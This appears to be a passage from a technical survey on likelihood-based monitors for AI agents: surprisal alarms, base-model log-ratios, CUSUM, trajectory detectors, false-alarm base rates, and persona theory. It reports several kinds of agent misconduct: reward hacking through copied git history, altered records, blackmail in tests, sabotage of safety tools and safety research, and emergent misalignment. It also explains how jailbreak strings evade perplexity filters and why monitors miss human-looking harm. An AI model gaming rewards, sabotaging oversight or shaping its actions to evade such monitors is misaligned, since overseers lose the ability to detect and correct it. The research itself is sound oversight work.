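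Hodoscope can't replace a runtime alarm because it needs a collection of finished runs, a sensible comparison group and a person to judge the results. For an agent trained by RL, the comparison group could be an earlier checkpoint or a weaker agent. Hodoscope loses most of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. It may also miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one run, which could be the event an operator most wants to stop.

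Discovered exploits can still help improve a live monitor. Once a reviewer knows about the `git log` exploit, a simple rule can flag it as it happens. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of language-model judges. The AUC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini, AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.926 and the share of hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed what the judge looked for.

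## Surprisal alarms in other uses

Two older fields already use likelihood as an alarm. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection use it to look for inputs unlike a model's training data, and builders of prompt filters use it to look for attacks on chatbots. Both fields have labelled examples of what the alarm should catch. However, they score input from outside the model, while an agent's monitor scores text that the agent itself chose, which limits how much of their work applies to agents.

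### Unfamiliar data can look more likely

The traditional way to detect unusual inputs is to train a model on normal data and flag any input to which it assigns a low likelihood, which means a high surprisal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that such a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to normal ones. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored pictures of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs had an average surprisal of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the average house number was about 3,300 bits less surprising than the average new CIFAR-10 photograph.

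Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of image model made the same mistakes. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, didn't assign higher likelihood to the photographs. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference in likelihood using the mean and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density. A picture can have statistics that give it a high likelihood regardless of what it shows.

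### The most likely sequence is not a typical one

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 10.5 nats. It turns up only once in about 38,000 runs. An ordinary run has around ten tails and a surprisal of about 32.5 nats, give or take 6.6. Each of these sequences is less likely than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them. If 100 heads did come up, a reasonable person would suspect that somebody had swapped the coin, yet an alarm for high surprisal would not go off.

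Information theorists call the ordinary sequences the *typical set*. A sequence of $n$ draws belongs to it if its average surprisal is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy $H$:

$$\left|-\frac1n\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n)-H\right|\le\epsilon$$

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this definition into a two-sided alarm. The alarm compares the average surprisal of a batch of inputs with the average on the training data, and goes off if the difference in either direction exceeds a margin set from held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of normal batches.

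The test fails when unfamiliar data has the same distribution of surprisal as the training data, because no threshold on surprisal, one-sided or two-sided, can separate the two. A different image model, trained on clothing, gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same distribution of surprisal as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the batches of letters, even when each held 25 pictures.

For an agent, surprisal below the range might reveal a loop in which it repeats one command, since a base model soon learns to predict the repetition. The range has to be centred using the agent's own normal runs, because RL can make text less surprising to the base model than the base model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly found that the average surprisal of real training data made a much better centre than the average over the model's samples. But their batches contained independent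 images, while the turns of one episode are not independent, so a monitor can't assume that ten turns provide as much evidence as ten images.

### Dividing out the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA from kinds of bacteria that a model hadn't seen. Likelihood alone gave an AUC of only 0.626. The scores depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a sequence, which does little to identify the bacterium. Images of clothing and digits had a similar problem, with a correlation of 0.85 between likelihood and the number of black pixels.

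Their remedy treats an input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, with $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They train a second model on the same data after randomly changing some of the letters or pixels, which damages the meaningful patterns and leaves the general statistics mostly intact. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}\approx\ln\frac{p_{\text{normal}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{background}}(x_S)}$$

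A *low* ratio triggers the alarm. The AUC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. The bacteria test is more realistic, and its AUC is still too low for a practical alarm.

The result also depends on the choice of background. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the method has two settings to tune and needs both models to capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues tuned those settings on a separate set of unfamiliar data, which an operator worried about unknown misbehaviour doesn't have. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), a ratio of this kind separated photographs from very dark house numbers with an AUC of 0.995, but the AUC fell to 0.312 when the house numbers were very bright.

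### The same ratio with the opposite alarm

The formula has the same form as the log-ratio between a policy and its base model, with the policy as the normal model and the base model as the background. However, Ren's alarm goes off when the ratio is low, meaning the normal model assigns the input no higher likelihood than the background model does, whereas the agent monitor goes off when the ratio is high, meaning the policy assigns an action a much higher likelihood than the base model does.

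The difference comes from who wrote the text. An agent that samples from its own policy rarely writes text with a very low log-ratio. The chance that its total log-ratio ever falls to −6.9 nats is at most one in 1,000, by the argument behind the sequential test with the two models swapped. A low-ratio alarm on the agent's own text could therefore catch a sampling fault or text inserted by someone else, but not a habit the policy has learned. To catch a learned habit this way, an operator would need a third model, trained only on runs that people had checked, to represent normal behaviour.

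Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, applied the ratio to language models, with the pretrained model as the background and a fine-tuned version as the model of normal text. After fine-tuning on posts from internet newsgroups, they tried to pick out sentences from film reviews. With Llama 2 7B, likelihood had an AUC of 0.008, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and the ratio had an AUC of 1.000. Text length exaggerates this contrast, because the newsgroup posts are much longer and total likelihood falls with length. On short requests to a digital assistant, where topic was the main difference, the AUC was 0.821 for likelihood and 0.917 for the ratio.

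The ratio did worse than likelihood on one set of spam text messages, scoring 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which make the messages unlike ordinary language. Both models assign such text low probability, so the effect cancels in the ratio, as it can in an agent's log-ratio.

In their experiment closest to an agent's situation, they scored answers that the fine-tuned model had written itself. They took one model trained on mathematics and another trained on law, and asked each one questions from outside its field. The score was the answer's probability under the pretrained model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model, both given the question. The logarithm of this score is the usual log-ratio with its sign reversed. The table gives the score's AUC for telling outside questions from questions in the model's own field.

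| Fine-tuned model | Reading comprehension | Yes-or-no questions | Everyday physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.39 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |

For the mathematics model, answers to outside questions had a lower log-ratio than usual, and for the law model they had a higher one. A score with an AUC near zero separates the two groups very well once its sign is flipped, but an operator who had set the alarm's direction on the mathematics model would have had it backwards for the law model. Differences in answer length may explain some of this, since the scores are totals. Scoring the answers without the question in the context gave AUCs above 0.5 in all six cases, from 0.61 to 0.99.

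### Perplexity filters for attack prompts

Some attacks on chatbots append to a request a string, found by automatic search, that makes the model comply when it would normally refuse. The early strings looked like gibberish, so a perplexity threshold was an obvious defence. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored about 1,400 such prompts with GPT-2 and found that nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, which is a mean surprisal above 6.9 nats per token.

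Some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These prompts were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but missed all 23 jailbreaks that people wrote, because those read like ordinary text.

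Length helped partly because perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, so the request and the attack string each count in proportion to their length. Suppose the request averages 3 nats per token and a 20-token attack string averages 8. With a 15-token request, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 350. With a 500-token request, it has a perplexity of about 24, barely above the 20 of the request alone. In an informal replication, a simulation using only the length and perplexity of each part reproduced the pattern the attacks formed on a plot of perplexity against length. A classifier that learns this pattern has learned something about how the researchers built their prompts, and it may not work on an attack string inside a long document.

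Attackers also responded to the filters by developing new search methods. These look for strings that are both effective and fluent, which removes much of the signal the filters rely on.

### Detecting a lasting change

A change-point detector looks for the moment when a stream of scores shifts and stays shifted. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) use a classical four-step rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

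1. Estimate the normal level and spread of the score. They take the median over the fixed system prompt, and a spread based on the median distance from it.
2. Convert each new score to $Z_t$, the number of spreads above the normal level.
3. Update a running total that can't fall below zero: $W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$. The allowance $k$ makes the total drain away when scores are normal.
4. Raise the alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The change probably began just after the last time the total was zero.

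Take a normal level of 2 nats, a spread of 1, $k=0.5$ and $h=4$.

| Token | Surprisal | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 (alarm) |

Token 2 is the most surprising, but the running total falls again after it. Tokens 5 to 8 are each less surprising than token 2, but together they raise the total enough to set off the alarm. The rule marks token 5 as the start of the change.

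Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attack prompts from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts to have the same spread of perplexity as the three most fluent families. This was meant to make perplexity over the whole prompt useless as a detector, and its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six chat models. Their main detector tracks the entropy of each next-token distribution instead of surprisal, and uses $k=0$. The table gives results on Llama 2 7B. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A detector that flagged every prompt in this balanced set would score 0.67.

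| Detector | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average surprisal in any 15-token window | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| CUSUM on entropy | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| CUSUM on surprisal | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Accumulating the scores mattered more than which score was used. Surprisal did better than entropy here, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for their main results because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. On another model, Vicuna-7B, CUSUM on entropy only matched the best window.

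The detector's error rates are too high for an agent that acts many times. On a smaller set of prompts, it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged 18% to 29% of harmless prompts, depending on how the researchers sampled them. At 18%, a detector run on every turn would raise about nine false alarms in a harmless 50-turn episode. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested on that family, F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. Part of that drop is due to the test, which included only 100 to 312 attacks but all the harmless prompts, so false alarms lowered F1 more.

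A more promising use is to decide when to run a check that takes more compute. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4% were attacks, the detector's score determined which ones went to LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies unsafe text. This cut calls to LLaMA Guard by 42% and lowered the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%. A base-model monitor could select agent actions for closer review in the same way.

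CUSUM would suit an agent whose behaviour drifts and then stays improbable under the base model. It suits the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment less well, because most of that agent's distance from the base model came in a few early replies, and the running total might never reach the threshold. CUSUM's classical guarantees also require the log-likelihood ratio between behaviour after and before the change, which an operator can't compute without a model of the misbehaving agent.

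### Detectors trained on agent runs

Two systems from 2026 learn about normal and faulty behaviour from recorded agent sessions instead of general text. They look for mistakes, unlike classifiers trained to spot reward hacks.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses 5,752 good sequences of steps as its examples of normal behavior, some from business assistants in fields such as banking and telecoms and some from the harmless part of a safety dataset. A small network compresses each sequence into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild it, while a second part checks whether the sequence fits the task. A sequence that the network rebuilds badly is unlike the ones it learned from, so the rebuilding error plays much the same role as surprisal under a model of normal agent runs.

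Advani created anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sequences. In one example, an assistant that should be changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new apps to download. The network's F1 score was 0.88 on the business sessions and 0.94 on the others. Standard outlier detectors that averaged all the steps into one vector reached at most 0.69, because the average hid the bad step. The network takes about 32 milliseconds per sequence, while a language-model judge takes more than half a second, so the network could run before each action.

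On two outside collections of failures, the network detected 86% of 3,802 cases from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so the false-positive rate couldn't be measured, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. F1 also fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with eleven or more, and eleven steps is short for a modern agent.

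In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from expert sessions in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They corrupted one step, labelled it as the error, and had a language model continue the session in a way that was consistent with it. Some of the resulting sessions fail, some succeed after pointless loops, and some continue when the agent should have stopped. The dataset pairs these sessions with the originals, for a total of 63,484 sessions, half of them normal.

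A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 81.8%, up from 70.4% without this training, and identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. When Liu and colleagues left the household tasks out of training, F1 on them was still 83.1%, so the model had learned something that transfers between kinds of task. Identifying the faulty step transferred less well, at 38.3%.

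Both sets of anomalies may contain clues that real misbehaviour lacks. Inserting steps makes a sequence longer, and a continuation by a different language model may differ in style from the original session. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity in relying on GPT-5's errors. Human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of TrajAD's error categories in a sample of 500, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the errors are realistic.

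The larger gap is that the detectors are trained on inserted errors, while an agent that exploits its reward is following a learned strategy. An inserted error does nothing for the task, so it clashes with the steps around it, and the detectors learn to find that clash. The exploiting agent's steps fit together and lead to the result it was trained to get. When a coding agent copies the solution from a project's history, as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the session can be short, coherent and successful. A detector trained on loops, wrong tools and irrelevant detours could easily rate that session above an honest attempt with several false starts.

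## Unusual behaviour that is harmless

A distance alarm also flags agents for doing something new but harmless. Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of false alarms limits how an operator can use the alarm.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

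Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that had beaten the European champion five months earlier. They trained one network on 30 million positions from human games, and on new positions it picked the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself and learned by RL, until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. A third network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During play, a search looks ahead through possible moves and gives each move $a$ a bonus

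$$u(a)\propto\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the human-trained network's probability for the move and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with what a person might play and leaves it when the estimated results are good enough. The human-trained network guided this search better than the stronger RL network did. Silver and colleagues' guess is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on one.

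After the match, Google used its own data to estimate that a human would play move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. AlphaGo plays whichever move its search has visited most, so its own probability for the move was close to 1 and the log-ratio was also about 9.2 nats. In the teaching experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a budget of 10 nats was enough to move an agent part of the way towards saying nothing. The Go figure covers a single move and the teaching figure a whole episode, but an alarm set at 9 nats would respond in much the same way to a widely admired Go move and to a teacher that keeps falling silent.

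Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, by Google's estimate. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If nearly all of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000, they add up to 2.5%, so up to one human move in 40 could be this improbable even under a perfect model of human play.

AlphaGo's move 37 was probably sound, though some people doubt that it was brilliant. A commenter on the forum post *what was so great about move 37* checked it with KataGo, a later and stronger program, and found that it didn't change the estimated probability of victory. That estimate already assumes good play, so even an excellent move usually leaves it unchanged and only a bad one lowers it. A monitor that flagged a sound move would be raising a false alarm, even if the move wasn't brilliant.

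New play is also normal among people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. By move 21, 99% of opening sequences differed from those in every earlier game in the data. A warning for any sequence never seen before would therefore be useless, because nearly every game would trigger it. The moves themselves didn't necessarily have high surprisal, since a sequence can be new even if each move in it is likely.

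Human play also changed. After 2016, players departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before then, the moves that made a game new scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality, and afterwards the gap was only about 0.09. Novelty also rose among moves that differed from the AI's choice, so players weren't just copying the AI. A reference model trained on games up to 2015 would probably assign lower probability to the moves of today's professionals than to those of their predecessors, although today's professionals play better.

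### How human-like a strong player can be

Strong play doesn't always require unusual moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added search to networks that imitate human players, and varied how strongly the search favoured the networks' moves. The table gives the share of human moves each version predicted correctly.

| Game and players | Imitation alone | With well-tuned search | With the weakest pull towards the imitator |
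|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, online players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The search versions won more than 85% of their games against the imitators and still predicted people's moves slightly better, probably because good players look ahead and plain imitation captures this poorly. In chess, prediction improved more for stronger players.

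Jacob and colleagues used a KL penalty to pull an agent towards human play in a version of the board game Diplomacy where players can't talk. As in KL-penalised training, the best policy for fixed reward estimates is the imitator reweighted by $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the estimated reward of an action and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. An action with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes more likely than one with a probability of 1 in 2 only if its estimated reward is higher by more than $\lambda\ln 5{,}000$, or about $8.5\lambda$. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, this gap is 0.85 at $\lambda=0.1$, which would almost never occur, and 0.0085 at $\lambda=0.001$, which could occur often.

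At $\lambda=0.1$, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda=0.001$, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty. Two agents trained by RL without such a penalty predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then added the penalty to RL training. Their agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. Its two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, trained by self-play without human data, ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it played at least at expert level. Three expert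 players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

One version of Diplodocus, trained with a KL penalty, got much stronger while its policy network still predicted human moves well. Another agent started from human imitation but trained without the penalty, and it drifted away from human play. Starting from a human-like model therefore isn't enough to keep an agent human-like, and RL recipes that drop the KL penalty may cause similar drift.

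These results are encouraging up to expert human level, but a monitor needs evidence they don't provide. Predicting a person's top choice about half the time doesn't rule out rare, very strange moves in the other half. Diplodocus also played most turns with a much weaker pull towards human play ($\lambda=10^{-4}$) than it assumed for some of its opponents, so its moves may have been less human than its network's predictions suggest. In Diplomacy, following conventions helps an agent because the other players follow them too. An agent that works alone on a program or a proof has no other players to coordinate with, so its reward gives it less reason to do things the human way.

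### Where agents get their harmless surprises

Language-model agents have duller sources of novelty than Go programs, and they meet them all day.

| Source | Why the base model's probability is low | Which score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tool syntax | ordinary text contains few tool calls | both |
| Software released after pretraining | the base model never saw its commands | surprisal, and the log-ratio if later training covered it |
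| Private code | no public text contains its names | surprisal, mostly at first use |
| Random file names and keys | nobody could predict them | surprisal |
| Terse working notes | people write fuller sentences for readers | both, if RL shortened the notes |
| Correct but unfamiliar solutions | people usually do it another way | both |

A standard random identifier contains 122 random bits, so an agent that makes one up to name a temporary file adds about 85 nats of surprisal, nine times as much as move 37. But the log-ratio would stay near zero if both models treated the digits as random. Names from new software and private code have lower surprisal once the agent has read the documentation, because they are then in the reference model's context too.

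These sources have rarely been measured in live agents. The closest evidence is that Singhal and colleagues had to exclude tool-call formatting from their scores, and that some harmless prompts with code or misspellings looked stranger than attacks in Alon and Kamfonas's data.

Unfamiliar solutions are the most awkward case, because they are often why someone wanted the agent. Hassabis gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices. Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out the algebra, whether or not a person would have thought of it. A new idea also doesn't have to produce a high distance score, because a new algorithm may consist of ordinary lines of code combined in a new way.

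### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose an agent takes a million actions and ten of them are harmful. An alarm that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones catches nine of the ten, and it also goes off for about 10,000 harmless actions. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{10\times 0.9}{10\times 0.9+999{,}990\times 0.01}\approx\frac{9}{10{,}009}\approx 0.09\%$$

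or about one in 1,100. If each episode has 50 actions and the false alarms are independent, about 40% of harmless episodes set off at least one.

A higher threshold triggers fewer false alarms but also catches less harmful behaviour. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, the trade-off looks like this:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 |
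|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2.6 |

This is an optimistic case for the alarm. The curves correspond to an AUC of 0.995, while the best activation detectors in Johnston and colleagues' tests averaged about 0.85. Harmless surprisal probably also has a longer upper tail than a bell curve because of things like random file names, so a high threshold could remove most real catches and keep many false alarms.

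Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare in practice, although the figure of ten in a million is only an illustration. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest severity level. An alarm that flagged 1% of just ten million sessions would have produced 100,000 alerts. OpenAI counted alerts rather than confirmed harm, so its figures exclude anything the monitor missed.

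An operator also can't simply pass 10,000 alarms to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions with an agent that asked permission for its commands. When the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer with a 5% chance of catching each of nine real alarms would have a 63% chance of missing all nine. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with those. Still, real users approve 97% of such prompts. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, however, so people seem to look more carefully at questions that are rarer and more important.

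### Ranking and consequences

Reviewers can still use a score that is too unreliable for blocking actions to choose what to read first. Under the same bell curves, the 105 or so highest-scoring actions would contain four or five of the ten harmful ones, whereas 105 actions chosen at random would contain about 0.001 on average. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, ranking by comparison between groups of agents reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23, but ranking by rarity alone sometimes did worse than random order. Reviewing actions afterwards also cannot prevent immediate harm, such as the deletion of a database.

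Whether to block an action like that depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed one. If there are 9 real alarms for every 10,000 false ones, blocking the action is worthwhile if the harm it would cause is more than about 1,100 times as bad as an unnecessary block. Deleting a company's customer records is easily that harmful, but giving a file a bad name isn't. So an operator could set a low threshold for surprising actions that can't be undone, and ignore the score for edits to a scratch file.

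A command's text may not contain enough information to judge its consequences. For example, pushing code to a private repository is routine, but the same push to a public one can be a leak. Anthropic's permission system for its coding agent therefore checks where the code is going and doesn't measure how rare the action is. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system allows read-only tools and edits inside the project, and sends riskier actions to a language model that judges their real-world effect and whether the user authorised them.

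That model works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. The figures are good evidence for using a first filter that takes little compute.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

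The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions, all cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, an error that a distance score wouldn't correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 false alarms. Users can tolerate that because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

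A base-model score could serve as a quick filter of this kind, since it takes one pass through the reference model and no reasoning. However, the second stage would check only the actions that the filter flagged. If only half of all harmful actions are surprising, a system that checks only surprising actions will miss at least the other half. It would be safer to keep an existing filter and use the score to send additional actions to the second stage. In Anthropic's system, the quick filter would pass about 85,000 of a million harmless actions to the slower check. Sending the most surprising 1% of all actions there too would add at most 10,000, or about 12% more work, and could catch some of the harmful actions that the quick filter had missed.

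## Harmful behaviour that looks human

A distance alarm can also fail to go off while an agent does serious harm, because base models learn from text that contains many examples of people behaving badly. Much of the misconduct that researchers find in agents is the kind people commit at work. In case studies by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The `git log` trick that Zhong and colleagues uncovered was even more ordinary.

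Pretraining text also contains many stories about AI systems that misbehave. Anthropic traced Claude's choice to blackmail people in test scenarios to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says its newer models no longer do this, but an AI that schemes to stay switched on is still a familiar character in the text that base models are trained on.

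### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a harmful agent might act like a person. To predict text well, a base model has to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If the training examples show the Assistant doing something, the model shifts towards the kind of character who would do that. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous AI behaviour to "look familiar to humans" and to come from traits like ambition or resentment.

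Evidence for the persona account includes *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests. In other conversations, it expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. On this account, someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training gives more weight to malicious characters. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the prompts ask for insecure code, since a helpful person might also write it on request.

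Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect. The feature was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model already had. RL can produce a similar change. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do.

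In its strictest form, the persona account puts a limit on the log-ratio. Suppose the base model is a mixture of characters with weights $w_k$, where character $k$ would write text $x$ with probability $p_k(x)$, and training only changes the weights to $v_k$. Then

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\frac{\sum_k v_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)}\;\le\;\max_k\frac{v_k}{w_k}$$

because each term in the upper sum is at most $\max_k v_k/w_k$ times the matching term below. If training raises a malicious character's weight from 1% to 50%, the log-ratio of anything the agent writes is at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats, even over a whole episode. The 228 nats in Zhu and colleagues' successful runs suggest that real RL changes much more than these weights, and a shift of 3.9 nats would be easy to miss among them.

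### Objections to the persona account

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong, and are unsure how complete even the looser one is. RL can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in Go programs that never saw a human game. They also cite small pretrained models that seemed to learn new chess skills during fine-tuning, and they expect larger training runs to allow more behaviour that belongs to no character.

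One rival view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. A distance alarm might go off when the network stopped acting as the Assistant, but would have little to detect before then. Training might instead build a simple "router" that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to lie, or it could pass those questions to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character's answers would be honest and unsurprising, although the system as a whole would be deceptive.

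Marks and colleagues also report one of the few direct comparisons between a base model's probabilities and those of its trained version. They wrote prompts in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids, and had the model continue the text from the point where the coin lands. On one prompt, it gave the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the other 1%, while the base model typically gave each about 50%. Counting only these two outcomes, the log-ratio for the preferred one is about 0.68 nats, and even a completely biased coin couldn't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. A monitor could therefore detect the bias only by accumulating evidence over many flips. Twenty flips like this one would add up to nearly 14 nats.

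### After the first bad step

One bad action makes further bad actions more likely under the base model. Suppose that 1% of the characters who fit the context are dishonest. A dishonest character takes a bad step half the time, and an honest one takes it once in a thousand. The first bad step has a probability of about 0.6%, or 5.1 nats of surprisal. After that step, the character is probably dishonest, so the second bad step has a probability of 42% (0.9 nats) and the third has 50% (0.7 nats). As with the silent teacher, most of the distance comes at the start. A motive in the context, such as a message that the agent will be replaced tomorrow, could make even the first bad step fairly likely.

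Tests of trained models show a similar difference between starting sabotage and continuing it. The UK's AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. AISI couldn't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised a test, and it didn't measure any base model's probabilities.

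### How text about AI changes a base model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AI affect a base model's predictions. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations.

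The models then answered 4,174 questions as an AI. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
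|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

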